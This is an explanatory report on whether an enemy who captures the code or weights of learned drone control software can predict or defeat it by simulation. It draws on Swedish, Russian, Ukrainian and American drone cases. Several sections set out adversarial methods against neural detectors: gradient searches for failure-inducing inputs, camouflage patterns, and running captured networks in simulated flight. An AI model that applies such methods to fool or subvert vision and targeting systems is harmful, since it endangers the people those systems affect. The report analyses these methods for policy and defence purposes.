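# Whether an enemy who obtains the code of learned military control software can predict it by simulation

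## Learned control software and what an enemy can obtain

A learned controller is control software whose behaviour comes partly from a neural network. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, and the numbers in it, called weights, determine what it computes. Training sets the weights automatically, adjusting them over thousands of labelled pictures or simulated flights until the outputs are mostly right. Drones and other weapons increasingly carry such software, largely because it lets a drone finish an attack after jamming has cut the radio link to its pilot. Some of these drones come down on enemy ground with the software on board, and an enemy may also get it by hacking the firms that wrote it.

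Suppose an enemy has a working copy of the program that will fly tomorrow's drones, and a data centre to run it in. It can start the copy in any situation it can describe, record what the copy does, and repeat this millions of times overnight. Nobody could do that with a captured pilot. How well the enemy can then predict the drones depends first on which parts of the program are learned, and on which of the several things called "the code" the enemy has.

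### The parts of a learned controller

*From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by the software company Scaleout Systems, describes a Swedish drone system tested at −18 °C over a snow-covered site in Karlskoga. The drone looked for military vehicles, chose one and closed in on it. No operator steered it during the pursuit. All the computing ran on board, on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer that hobbyists can buy.

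The software takes its input from a camera recording 30 frames a second and from whatever sensors measure the drone's position and attitude. (Scaleout advertises the flight as GPS-free but lists GPS drift among its sources of error, so the drone evidently made some use of satellite positioning.) Each frame goes to the object detector, a neural network called YOLOv8 Nano, the smallest of a widely used family. For every object it recognises, the detector outputs a class (here missile launcher, command vehicle or radar vehicle), a box around the object in the image, a confidence score and a timestamp. It takes about 30 milliseconds to process a frame, during which a drone flying at 20 metres a second travels 60 centimetres.

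A box in an image is not yet a place on the ground. To get the distance, the navigation software uses the geometry of a pinhole camera and the known size of the vehicle:

distance = focal length × true width ÷ width in the image

If a detector draws a box 40 pixels wide around an 8-metre truck, seen side-on through a lens with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the truck is 200 metres away. If the box is one pixel too narrow, the estimate becomes 205 metres. Scaleout reports errors of 0.5 to 5 per cent for single frames, and reduces them by averaging over successive frames, giving more weight to frames with higher confidence. The averaged position came within one or two metres of the true position.

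The policy is the rule that turns what a system observes into what it does. In this drone, it consists of a weighted formula that scores every detected vehicle and ranks them by score, and some rules for switching between modes. If the chosen vehicle disappears from view, the drone flies to the vehicle's last observed position and keeps looking. Once the detector finds the vehicle again with enough confidence, a PID controller takes over the steering. This standard type of controller computes a correction from the present error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing. In this drone, it runs 30 to 50 times a second.

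A conventional autopilot runs below these layers, keeping the aircraft stable and converting steering commands into motor speeds. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* lists support for PX4, an autopilot with public source code. The last part is mission data, which is whatever the crew loads for one sortie, such as maps, target classes, orders and encryption keys. Scaleout's ranking criteria are mission data because the user can set them for each mission.

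The detector is the only part of the chain that Scaleout describes as trained. People wrote the rest, and a competent engineer with the source code could read it. But the detector comes first, and every later part depends on the detector's output. If the detector misses a truck, the formula never scores that truck.

Other designs let the network make more of the decisions. Scout AI, an American startup, has shown a system in which AI models choose the actions. According to TechSpot, a model with more than 100 billion parameters (essentially weights) planned the mission and handed tasks to models of about 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and on drones. Because the policy in such a system is learned, an enemy could find out much less from the source code about which target the system would choose.

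### How much of a weapon fielded in 2026 is learned

Scaleout's software also flew in a demonstration for ALMA, a loitering-munition programme of the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that after one press of a button, the drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive, all in under 320 seconds. It needed no radio link, but Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, adds that the link stayed up throughout, with a pilot on standby, and that people had set the parameters. As of September 2026 there was no procurement order and no combat use.

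The weapons that armies fire in large numbers are mostly simpler. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes several Russian types. The Molniya is a cheap attack drone made of foam and plywood. Its operator locks onto a target, and if the link then fails, onboard vision software tracks the target by contrast and motion until impact. The software does not classify objects, so it cannot tell a tank from a tractor. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 version in September 2025, against roughly 400 of the more expensive Lancet. The Lancet does have trained networks for recognising targets and refining the final approach, but a ground station picks the target and sends the coordinates. One Lancet operator described an aid called "Ira" that takes over at the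 end. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of a Lancet hitting a naval drone thought a person was flying the Lancet.

On the Ukrainian side, Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, cites guidance modules that cost $300 per drone and writes that all unmanned systems still need at least one human pilot. This is partly because the best detectors that fit on small onboard computers perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. In August 2026, Dmytro Zhluktenko, a Ukrainian analyst and former drone operator, said that some drones can fly a route alone by matching camera images to stored satellite maps, but that everything then deployed kept a person largely in the loop (УНІАН, *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*).

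The Russian V2U is the main exception. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) reports that examples Ukrainians recovered in late 2025 carried a small Nvidia computer and none of the communications equipment that would suggest an operator. Bondar concludes that Russia has likely fielded a fully autonomous weapon. The lack of communications equipment is good evidence that nobody steers the V2U after launch, but weaker evidence of how it picks targets. For its targeting, Bondar relies on its observed behaviour in battle. Steckler's statement that every system needs a pilot comes in a passage about Ukrainian drones, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. In other cases, people and software share the targeting. When a Russian drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 and killed three civilians, people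 had chosen the station as the target area and software chose the aim point. According to Salon, drones with autonomous functions make up a small percentage of the millions that both sides have used.

Full autonomy and learning are separate properties. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radars on its own, as Amir notes, and homing on a radar's emissions requires no neural network. An enemy with a stolen copy is concerned with how much of the weapon's behaviour comes from software, and how much of that software nobody can read.

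### Six things that can leak

Source code is the text that programmers wrote. For the hand-written parts of a controller, it is close to a full explanation, because an enemy can look up the scoring formula, the confidence threshold for resuming pursuit and the constants in the PID controller. For the neural network, it gives only the architecture, meaning the number of layers and how they connect. The same architecture can detect missile launchers, tumours or bad welds, depending on its weights. Scaleout's detector uses YOLO, whose source code is published by Ultralytics, the company behind it, so a spy who stole only the detector's source code would get little that isn't already free to download.

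The spy should have taken the network's weights, which can be small enough to email. Ultralytics (2026) gives the size of the YOLOv8 Nano model as about 10.7 megabytes. With the weights and a program that runs them, an enemy can input a picture of a snow-covered truck and see how the network responds, which nobody could work out by reading the few million numbers that make up the weights.

An enemy may obtain that program without its source code. The drone itself carries a compiled program, in machine instructions that a processor can execute but a person can read only with much labour. This hardly matters for prediction by simulation, because a captor with compatible hardware can run the compiled program as well as its owner can. If that hardware is a Jetson, the captor can buy one. A drone that processes its own images must also carry its weights, so one intact wreck can supply both the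 program and the weights, unless anti-tamper measures keep the captor from reading or running the software.

Mission data can make the same program behave differently. Scaleout's formula is not public, so this example uses invented numbers and scores each target by multiplying confidence by priority. The detector reports a radar vehicle with confidence 0.7 and a command vehicle with confidence 0.9. If the crew has given radars a priority of 5 and command vehicles 3, the scores are 3.5 and 2.7, and the drone goes for the radar. If the priorities are swapped, the scores become 2.1 and 4.5, and it goes for the command vehicle. An enemy who has the program but not tomorrow's settings can work out both cases without knowing which one it will meet. A drone that falls today holds today's orders, which become less useful with time, although its stored maps may show where the owner plans to fly, and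 keys still in use may give access to the owner's communications. Scaleout's drone also keeps a database of detections that it shares with other drones in its swarm, so a wreck could reveal what the others had seen.

The owner normally keeps the training data and the simulator. Ultralytics reports that Scaleout trains on hundreds of gigabytes of field footage and that the footage never leaves the site, so an enemy would have to break into the ground station or its network to get it. The training data would show the enemy which conditions the model was never trained on, such as fog, perhaps, or vehicles under netting. The enemy could also use the data to train a rough substitute for the model without having its weights. With the owner's simulator, the enemy would not have to build its own, and could see which situations the owner had thought to test. Recovering the footage from the model looks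 difficult. Scaleout says that its team tried to reconstruct images from the model updates that its stations exchange, and that in realistic settings the attempts often failed. But Scaleout sells this system, and an exchanged update differs from a finished set of weights, so the result only partly answers whether an enemy could recover footage from a captured model.

The last item is the seed, the secret starting number from which a program generates its random choices. No step in Scaleout's published description involves a random draw, so a seed would add nothing there. Suppose instead that a drone dodges left or right at random, with equal odds. An enemy with only the program would know the odds, but one that also had the seed and a count of the draws so far could work out which way the drone will dodge next.

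### Running the copy

White-box access means the ability to read and run the software, including its weights and the values inside the network as it runs. Black-box access means seeing only the inputs and outputs. The difference matters most to someone searching for an input that makes the network fail. For example, a truck detector might take a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels, which contains about 1.2 million numbers. Someone with white-box access can use calculus to work out, in a single backward pass through the network, how a small change in each number would raise or lower the detector's confidence that the image shows a truck. They can then change the image to lower that confidence, and repeat. With black-box access, the crude way to get the same information is to alter one number at a time and run the detector about 1.2 million times. Cleverer methods need far fewer runs, but they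 still have to estimate these effects because they cannot compute them directly.

Black-box access varies widely. An enemy that captures a sealed but working drone can test it on as many images as it likes. An army that only watches drones overhead sees a few flights, in conditions it did not choose, and has to guess what images their cameras received.

With either kind of access, simulation has a point only because the copy and the original behave alike. In principle they do. A digital computer that starts with the same program, the same memory contents and the same inputs produces the same outputs. Random choices make no exception as long as they come from a seed, because a formula then generates every "random" number from the one before. (Some chips draw randomness from physical noise instead, and in that case there is no seed to steal.) Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability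 Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, define the whole loop in two lines. N is the network, P is the physical system it controls, x is the state of that system and u is the command:

u_k = N(x_{k−1})

x_k = P(x_{k−1}, u_k)

From a starting state x_0, the first line gives the first command and the second gives the next state. That state goes back into the first line, and the process repeats until the flight ends. There are no other inputs, so x_0 determines every later state and command. For a real drone, x must also include stored data, such as the last known position of a truck, and the current value of the drone's random-number generator. A real drone's network also receives a camera image of the state, whereas the network in the definition receives the state itself.

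A stolen program with its weights gives the enemy N, apart from small differences in rounding and timing between computers. It does not give the enemy P or x_0. For a drone over a battlefield, P includes the wind, the light on the snow and what the truck's crew decides to do. The enemy has to estimate both P and x_0 from its own models and intelligence, and the data centre will run the simulation just as fast if those estimates are wrong.

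## Four views of what a leak is worth

An enemy who has the program and its weights must still guess the wind, the light and where everything will be when the fight starts. Opinions differ on how much that matters. Some writers think having the copy is equivalent to having the force itself, while others think the enemy would learn little from it about a battle. A third group thinks the enemy can ignore most of the software's behaviour and look for one weakness. Some engineers would accept a leak, provided that the software is good enough, random enough or soon replaced.

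Most of these people were writing about how to hack or fool military AI in general, rather than about stolen drone software in particular. The most direct argument about captured software was in an online discussion of drone armies, between an engineer who builds networked control systems and a critic who thought a captured vehicle would reveal too much.

### The copy is the force

Armed forces already train against software imitations of their enemies. According to Autonomy Global's *AI-Powered Simulators Help Counter Evolving Drone Threats*, the Israeli Air Force passes new battlefield data on hostile drones to Elbit Systems, which developed its simulation centre, so that pilots can practise against the latest tactics. Elbit says the simulator can run more than 3,500 scenarios. But when Elbit has only such observations, it has to reconstruct how the drones behave, and reconstructions tend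 to contain the modeller's assumptions. *Are You REDy?*, an essay on designing future forces, lists this bias among the faults of present methods, along with simulated enemies that do not adapt. A stolen copy of the control software would remove the need to guess at the part of the drones' behaviour that the software determines.

Human troops never gave an enemy this opportunity. A captured pilot can refuse to talk, and may not know what he would do under fire. After one rehearsed ambush he would also expect the next, whereas restarting software returns it to its starting state. Suppose an attack lasts ten minutes and a simulator runs it 100 times faster than real time. A thousand computers could then rehearse six million attacks in ten hours. The enemy could vary its routes, decoys and timing at random and keep whatever worked, without understanding why the software acts as it does. The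 owner would have lost surprise and might not know it, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

Sherman and Jordan-Zoob, in *Hands-Off Weaponry Requires Hands-On Planning*, come close to this position. They expect weaker countries to steal cyber weapons from stronger ones and soon use them against their makers, because the code will be "totally in their hands". They think thieves who cannot get the source code will reverse-engineer the AI that controls the weapons. MIT Technology Review's *Military artificial intelligence can be easily and dangerously fooled* (2019) similarly warns that an enemy who knows how an algorithm works could make it useless or even turn it against its owners. Neither article explains how an enemy would get from knowing the code to beating it, a step that the millions of rehearsals would supply.

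The engineer in the online discussion proposed a design that makes the worry more serious, in which several vehicles in a swarm each run the same "commander" program. Given the same inputs and the same seed, all the copies issue the same orders, so the other vehicles can follow the majority, and the swarm loses nothing when a shell destroys one commander. This works only because each of those vehicles carries an exact model of the commander. An enemy who captured one intact would have that model too, which they could not get by capturing a private in a human army.

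### The copy says little about a battle

If ten drones can each be in any of 100 places, there are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible arrangements. A data centre simulating a million of them every second would need about three million years to cover them all. This count leaves out the weather, the targets and the defenders' possible actions. Those who believe in rehearsal can reply that the enemy needs to simulate only the arrangements it expects to meet or can bring about, which may be a tiny fraction of the total. The argument against the copy's usefulness therefore depends more on what happens within a single simulated battle than on the number of arrangements.

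An enemy with a perfect copy of the code still has to guess the orders the drones will receive and the images their cameras will record, and small errors in these guesses can grow. Suppose a drone attacks when its detector is at least 60 per cent confident. In the simulator, the detector reports 61 per cent for a certain truck, and the drone dives. In the real battle, a little haze lowers the figure to 59 per cent, and the drone flies on and finds a different vehicle. If the drones share their detections, the rest of the swarm also moves differently. Within minutes, the real battle may have little in common with the simulated one.

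The critic in the online discussion attacked the engineer's design by raising a problem that also supports this view. Identical commanders make the same decisions only if they receive identical information. Even the space shuttle's computers, which were connected by carefully designed wiring, had faults that made them disagree about what had happened. In one case, a single failed diode caused a four-way disagreement. If an owner cannot always keep its own copies synchronized over a radio link, an enemy's copy with no link should diverge sooner.

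The critic also described a small war game. Two allied armies face a faster enemy, which can attack along either of two roads or stay home to defend. The allies win if they meet the enemy together and lose if they meet it separately. Each ally can watch only one road. While their radio link works, they share what they see and always win. When the link fails, an ally who sees an empty road has to guess whether the enemy is on the other road or at home. The enemy can then win at least half the time by choosing at random.

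Now give the enemy the allies' software, and suppose the software guesses by a fixed rule. The enemy can look up the guess, go where the allies will not meet it together, and win every time the link is down. With the link up it still loses every time. The copy is worth a great deal or nothing, depending on a radio link that the copy says nothing about. (Of course, an enemy with a good jammer may be able to choose.)

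The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, holds that the interactions between opposing nations' military AI systems will be "impossible to model". It meant this as a warning about accidents and escalation. The warning applies to a system's owner as much as to an enemy who steals the code, because the owner may be no better at predicting what the system will do. Michael Kanaan, who led the US Air Force's part in Project Maven, a programme for identifying objects in aerial images, told MIT Technology Review that war is far more complex than a video game. He said so while complaining that anyone could use the code of the best game-playing systems, so he evidently did not think that complexity made a leak harmless.

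### One weakness is enough

A truck crew that wants to survive needs only one paint pattern that keeps the drone's detector from recognising the truck. It does not need to know what the drone would do in 10²⁰ situations, so the size of the state space (the set of all situations the drone and its surroundings can be in) protects the drone's owner much less. A large state space may even favour the attacker, because it offers more situations in which to find a failure, and the owner has to prevent failure in all of them.

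Marcus Comiter sets out this reasoning most fully in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 report for Harvard's Belfer Center. He expects armies to lose AI-equipped drones and weapons to the enemy routinely. The captor can then "back-solve" for patterns that fool the model on board, using textbook methods and free software. Good military training data is expensive, so the services will want to share it, along with the models trained on it. An attack developed against one system could then work against many. Comiter also expects a careful enemy to save the attack for a moment of extreme importance, so the owner may see no drop in performance before then.

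Shared software also changes the odds that a decoy fools every drone. If ten human pilots each have a one-in-ten chance of falling for a decoy, and they judge independently, the chance that it fools all ten is one in ten billion. Ten drones with the same software and the same view of the decoy will either all fall for it or all ignore it. The enemy can find out which beforehand by testing the decoy on its copy of the software.

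Several military officials have described autonomy as a weakness that an enemy can exploit. In Breaking Defense's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, Mike Kramer, who headed technology and strategy at the Pentagon's office for countering improvised threats, called it an "attack surface", meaning a set of points where an enemy can get at a system. He wanted American forces to attack the autonomy of enemy machines as well as the machines themselves. Nick Wager of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency said in the same article that an autonomous machine is easier to defeat than a human. Will Roper, then the US Air Force's head of acquisition, gave a reason in FlightGlobal (2020), saying that an AI system has to make a choice even when it meets something it has never seen.

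*Hacking AI*, by researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, describes machine learning as rife with vulnerabilities and notes that code for exploiting them has already spread widely. Maschmeyer concludes in *Subverting Skynet* (2022) that the strategic problems of deploying lethal autonomous weapons currently outweigh the opportunities. Shaoyuan Xie, one of the researchers behind FlyTrap, an attack on the vision systems of autonomous drones, makes a milder claim in *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* (2026), that such systems may need closer examination before people fully trust them in complex environments.

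An attack that works on a computer may fail in the field. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues examined this problem for RAND, an American research institute. Their study, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, finds that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. The enemy cannot normally alter the pixels inside a drone's camera, so it has to paint or cover a real object, and it needs to know a good deal about the system it wants to fool. Cheaper and more practical ways of hiding often exist, and a force that combines cameras with radar and intercepted signals is harder to fool with a pattern. But most of the drones this report covers have only one small camera, so they would be less protected than the multi-sensor system in the RAND study.

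### A leak is tolerable

An opponent who has read a complete program for perfect noughts and crosses can predict its every move and still never win. If drone software came close enough to perfect play, its owner could let the enemy read it. Some decisions, such as whether to dodge left or right, would lose if the enemy knew them in advance, so the software can make them at random using a seed the owner keeps secret. If an enemy who has read the software could still learn to beat it, the owner can replace it before they do.

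At the conference that Breaking Defense covered, Shane Shaneman of Carnegie Mellon University argued that the owner of an AI system should keep adjusting its weights, which he called "algorithmic agility". He said a system that does not change gives the other side time to find its weaknesses and optimise against them.

Zhang and colleagues draw the same lesson from the electronic warfare of the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's radio and radar. Success depended on how fast a side noticed that the enemy had beaten a device, withdrew it and issued another. For AI, they estimate that developing a patch or a new tactic takes days to weeks, sending out the software takes hours, and retraining people takes weeks. They cannot estimate how long it takes to notice the attack, which depends on luck and on how often someone checks. Comiter's careful enemy, who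 saves the trick for the decisive day, would exploit the delay before anyone notices.

The two studies also seem to contradict each other on whether patches work, but they mean different things. Comiter says that nobody can patch these vulnerabilities, whereas Zhang and colleagues say that updating a model is often trivial once its owner has detected an attack. MIT Technology Review mentions that Google updated its image-recognition service so that one published set of trick images no longer fooled it. Training a network to resist one known pattern is easy, but the network remains open to patterns that nobody has found yet, so an owner who patches this way will have to keep doing it.

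An owner can save time by preparing replacements in advance. In a scheme that Zhang and colleagues call shelved models, the owner splits its training data into, say, five parts, trains a separate network on each, deploys one and keeps the other four in reserve. If someone steals the deployed network's weights, the owner switches to the second. But each network has learned from only a fifth of the data, which makes it weaker and easier to fool. Zhang and colleagues judge that the scheme generally does more harm than good unless data is unlimited.

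Their own experiment suggests that even a free replacement would gain little against this kind of attack. They trained a small network that classified 73 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly, and then altered the pictures to fool it:

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
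| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

A thief whose stolen weights were out of date would probably still know the architecture. On these figures, replacing the weights would have raised the network's accuracy under attack from 8 per cent to about 15, and a drone that misidentified 85 per cent of what it saw would be of little use. The network and pictures were far simpler than a military system's, and the attack changed pixels directly, so the exact numbers will not apply to military systems. Still, they are evidence that new weights alone would not undo a leak.

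### Near-optimal play and glass jaws

The engineer in the online discussion thought a leak would be tolerable because vehicles in the field would carry only binaries, which are compiled programs, and neural network files. The simulators and testing tools, which the engineer put at 99 per cent of what anyone needs to build such a system, would stay at home. The critic replied that captors who can run a network can attack the drones without building any, by using calculus to search for inputs that make the network fail. The 99 per cent figure may be about right for manufacturing the weapon, but keeping those tools at home does not protect against an enemy who only wants to defeat it.

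The engineer's other reason was that the software would follow a near-optimal policy, which would leave an enemy nothing to exploit. In the engineer's account, it would have trained for millions of simulated years against software that played the enemy as well as possible. The critic asked for evidence that this kind of training gets close to perfect play in a complicated contest, and gave a mathematical reason for doubt. Some planning problems are known to be hard to solve even approximately, such as choosing the fewest observation posts that together overlook every street in a city. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists do not believe, no fast method can guarantee an answer as close to the best as one likes. Battles can contain such problems, and a commander program that met one would either need computing time that grows extremely fast with the number of vehicles or have to accept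 a plan that might be well short of the best.

This argument concerns worst cases, which might seldom come up by chance. The critic answered that in combat the enemy is looking for them. The engineer's own description of the commander program also fits badly with the claim that it is near-optimal. The program would make a limited number of informed guesses about where to place its troops, discard the impossible ones and take the best of the rest. That could be very good play, but nothing in the procedure shows that it is close to the best possible.

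The critic wrote "Beware glass jaws", comparing such software to a boxer who looks strong until one punch lands on the chin. The example was OpenAI Five, a set of programs that beat professional players at the video game Dota 2 and then lost ten games to a little-known team. The engineer called it a research prototype and said that an army could patch bugs in its software, with each new set of drones learning from those that fell. The critic pointed out that patching helps only if the war is still winnable. A commander who can plan for losing one drone in ten cannot plan for losing every key position at once to the same bug.

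They also disagreed about what information is worth. The engineer expected the side with more armed vehicles to win whatever the enemy knew. The critic replied by offering to play chess without a queen if the opponent could not see any of the critic's pieces. A player without a queen normally loses when both players can see the board. The offer shows that knowing where the pieces are can outweigh an advantage in material. Stolen weights reveal how the vehicles will respond rather than where they are, though stolen mission data might reveal their positions.

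The engineer eventually agreed that the critic's objections were correct but called them insufficient. The engineer also accepted that making the swarm robust to broken radio links would take years of work. Neither of them produced evidence on whether trained software gets close enough to perfect play.

### The questions that divide them

Most of the disagreement comes down to five questions of fact.

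1. **How complete is the copy?** Rehearsing a battle takes a program that runs, its weights and a good idea of the mission data. Finding a weakness may take much less, since the attacker in the RAND experiment did most of the damage without any of the owner's files.
2. **What can a computer work out from it?** Even with a perfect copy, listing every behaviour may be impossible. The enemy might still be able to prove something narrower, for instance that a drone starting from a certain area can never reach a certain bridge.
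3. **How faithful is the simulator?** If small errors in light or position fade away during a flight, six million rehearsals are worth having. If the errors grow, the enemy has rehearsed six million battles that will not take place.
4. **How easily can an enemy find a weakness that works outdoors?** Comiter and the RAND researchers differ mainly on this. It also tests the claim of near-optimal play, because a policy that loses badly to a cheap trick was not near-optimal.
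5. **Can the owner adapt in time?** The owner has to notice the leak or the attack, prepare a change that removes more than the one known trick, and get it onto the drones before the enemy has finished searching the new version.

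## What captured drones have given away, and how the software is protected

The fullest public account of a captor reading a drone's software comes from Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front. In May 2026, Russia began testing a new version of the Molniya drone there. The ordinary Molniya follows whatever its operator has locked onto. The new version had a camera but no antenna for steering it, and it carried a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer from the same family as the one in Scaleout's drone. The New York Times investigated one of the attacks with the help of Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. Meduza and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* summarise its findings.

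### A target list on an unencrypted computer

On 6 July, about six of these drones flew towards the city without emitting any radio signals. Operators had sent one to a particular petrol station and left the exact aim point to the software, which had learned to recognise propane tanks. On its approach, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The Insider names the dead as Oleksii Svirin, Roman Karpii and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student.

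Other drones of this type failed to explode and came down largely intact. Their computers had no encryption, so investigators could read what was stored on them. They found terrain images, which the drones could compare with their camera view to stay on course, and code that showed which kinds of object the drones were trained to recognise and attack.

The code was better evidence of autonomy than the missing antenna. As Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, a drone without an antenna might be flying a fixed route to fixed coordinates. A list of target classes makes sense only if the software helps choose the target. Outsiders have had to infer the V2U's autonomy from how it behaves in battle.

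Of the six things that can leak, Ukraine therefore got mission data and at least part of the program. It probably also got the weights, because a drone with no radio link has to carry its network on board. But none of the published accounts mentions anyone running that network. The investigators learned what the drone was looking for, but not how often it would recognise a propane tank at dusk or half hidden behind a van. To find that out, they would have to run the network on pictures of such scenes. The hardware for this is affordable, since Jetson Orin modules start at $249.

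Reading the target list alone would not have been enough to predict what happened on 6 July either. A reader would have expected an explosion at the tanks, but the people who died were beside an apartment building, because of a flight failure unrelated to the list.

Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told reporters that the software was a pre-programmed tool that had learned in virtual reality to track certain objects. If he is right, there is a simulator in Russia where it was trained. Ukraine has not reported obtaining the simulator.

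### The sheeting around the tanks

Zaporizhzhia's defences now include about 240 miles of anti-drone netting. According to Tom's Hardware, they also include plastic sheeting propped at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. No source says the city added the sheeting because investigators had read "propane tank" in the code, and people had an easier way to get the idea.

In a blog post for the Ukrainian site Oboz.ua before the July attack, Volodymyr Omelchenko cited reports that drones striking petrol stations in Kharkiv were mostly hitting the liquefied-gas equipment. He reasoned that this equipment stands apart and is easy to see, and advised owners to make it harder for cameras to pick out, for example by lighting it less at night. He worked this out from reports of what the drones had hit, without any captured code. 24 Kanal quoted the head of the regional administration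 as telling reporters that petrol stations in Zaporizhzhia had begun installing protection by 25 June.

Some of the plastic probably has nothing to do with recognition. In September, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist known as "Flash" who advises Ukraine's president, published a video of a petrol station surrounded by hanging PVC strips, like those in the doorway of a cold store. Focus reports that he described them as a barrier against small drones, including ones that a pilot steers by radio or optical fibre. The strips would be very unlikely to stop a human pilot from recognising the station.

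The captured code may still have played a part. Ukraine had found similar wrecks before 6 July, so the military could have read the target list early, and it would have had good reason to keep quiet about it. When Beskrestnov warned in July that Russia was using autonomous Molniyas on a large scale, he wrote that the military would work out how to respond without publicity. He had already asked people to report any fallen drones or parts (24 Kanal carried both appeals). The code could show target classes that no drone has attacked yet, which observing attacks could not. If the list had included electrical transformers, for example, Ukraine could have covered them before the first strike on one.

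### The Hornet in a virtual sky

The Hornet is an American-made attack drone with a wingspan of just over two metres, which Ukraine uses against lorries on roads up to 150 kilometres behind the Russian front. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, owns the company that makes it, which sources call either Swift Beat or Perennial Autonomy. In May 2026, Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reported that Russian forces had captured and dismantled a Hornet but had not found the software that makes it work. The article did not explain how the Ukrainian side knew that the Russians had not found the software.

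On 6 December, Dmitry Kuzyakin, general designer of the Russian drone developer Centre for Integrated Unmanned Solutions, told the state news agency TASS that the software was no longer out of reach. Vesti, the news site of Russian state television, quotes him as saying that his engineers had opened up the Hornet's "brains" using neural-network hacking algorithms and a system for virtualising flight. He said they had put the brains into a "cybernetic sleep" and made the drone fly, carry out missions, and find and destroy targets in that state until they fully understood how it worked. This, he said, had also given them access to protocols and data libraries that the Ukrainian army used.

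The metaphor describes hardware-in-the-loop simulation, a procedure that aircraft developers routinely use to test flight computers. The computer receives simulated camera images and sensor readings and responds with steering commands. The simulator works out where those commands would take the aircraft, then produces the next images from that position. In Schilling and Zimmermann's notation, N is the drone's own software and P is a simulated world that the captor has written. Kuzyakin did not say whether his engineers ran the original computer or copied its software onto another machine, but the loop is the same in both cases.

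The claim is technically plausible, but so far it rests on Kuzyakin's word alone. Life.ru and the other Russian outlets that carried the story all rely on the same TASS interview, and they report no recording, measurement or test result. Kuzyakin's company builds drones and gains from appearing able to crack American ones. No confirmation or denial has surfaced from Ukraine or the manufacturer, but one would expect both to stay silent whether or not the claim is true.

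Kuzyakin's own earlier remarks make the achievement look smaller. On 27 October, he said that the Hornet does not use "smart AI" at all, only pre-set algorithms for navigation and object recognition, according to Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026). By his account in 360.ru's *Особенностью беспилотника ВСУ Hornet назвали возможность двигаться без GPS*, the drone knows its starting point, its heading and how far it has to go. It flies to a road already in its map, turns to follow it and switches on recognition. In June, however, he had written in the newspaper Izvestia that the Hornet identifies targets and decides to strike without an operator, as Gazeta.ru reported.

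The June and October statements can both be true, because a program with fixed rules can choose a target without human approval. "Pre-set" does not rule out a neural network either, because training fixes the weights before the drone takes off. But if the October description is accurate, a captor hardly needs to simulate the first part of the flight, since the map shows which road the drone will follow. The captor cannot, however, get the next drone's map from one wreck.

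Accounts also differ on whether the software makes the final choice. In RFE/RL's article *Zebra Trucks*, a spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government programme for military technology, says that a human always authorises a strike. The same article describes an attack in which AI may flag several objects, an operator picks one, and the drone then dives on it unaided. If that is how Ukraine uses the Hornet, Russia could use a perfect copy of the software to predict which lorries the drone is likely to flag and how it will dive, but not which lorry the operator will pick.

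Kuzyakin claimed that his engineers understood the mechanism, but not that they could predict what a particular Hornet would do over a real road. Russia has presumably recorded some real Hornet attacks, so the engineers could test their predictions by recreating one in the simulator and checking whether the virtual drone takes the same path and hits the same vehicle. Kuzyakin mentioned no such comparison. He also did not say whether the engineers could read the network's weights or had only watched it respond to simulated scenes, which matters a great deal if they want to search for an image that defeats it.

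Yuri Knutov, a Russian military commentator, expects different benefits. He told Vzglyad that Russia would learn which radio frequencies the Hornet uses and could adjust its jammers, and that Russian engineers could borrow its machine vision. Knowing the frequencies may help only modestly, because Kuzyakin said in June that the Hornet can carry out its task without satellite navigation or a radio link. However, Ukrainian crews reportedly add Starlink terminals and other radio equipment to some Hornets.

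Russian drivers started trying to defeat the Hornet's detector well before December, by painting their lorries with zebra stripes and later with black-and-white swirls. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas told RFE/RL that such paint makes a vehicle look unlike anything in the detector's training images. Thinking of this doesn't require a stolen copy of the detector, but a copy would let the Russians compare a thousand patterns overnight and paint only the best one, instead of testing patterns on the road as the drivers had to.

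### Older wrecks and unprovable claims

Taking a drone apart does not always reveal much about its behaviour. Ukrainian military intelligence dismantled a V2U in June 2025, and the finding reported by Tom's Hardware concerns its components, an Nvidia Jetson Orin mounted on a Chinese carrier board. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian forces intercepted another V2U on the Pokrovsk front that October. Investigators have since linked the same module to an upgraded Shahed drone and the S-71M cruise missile. Component lists like these help governments trace suppliers.

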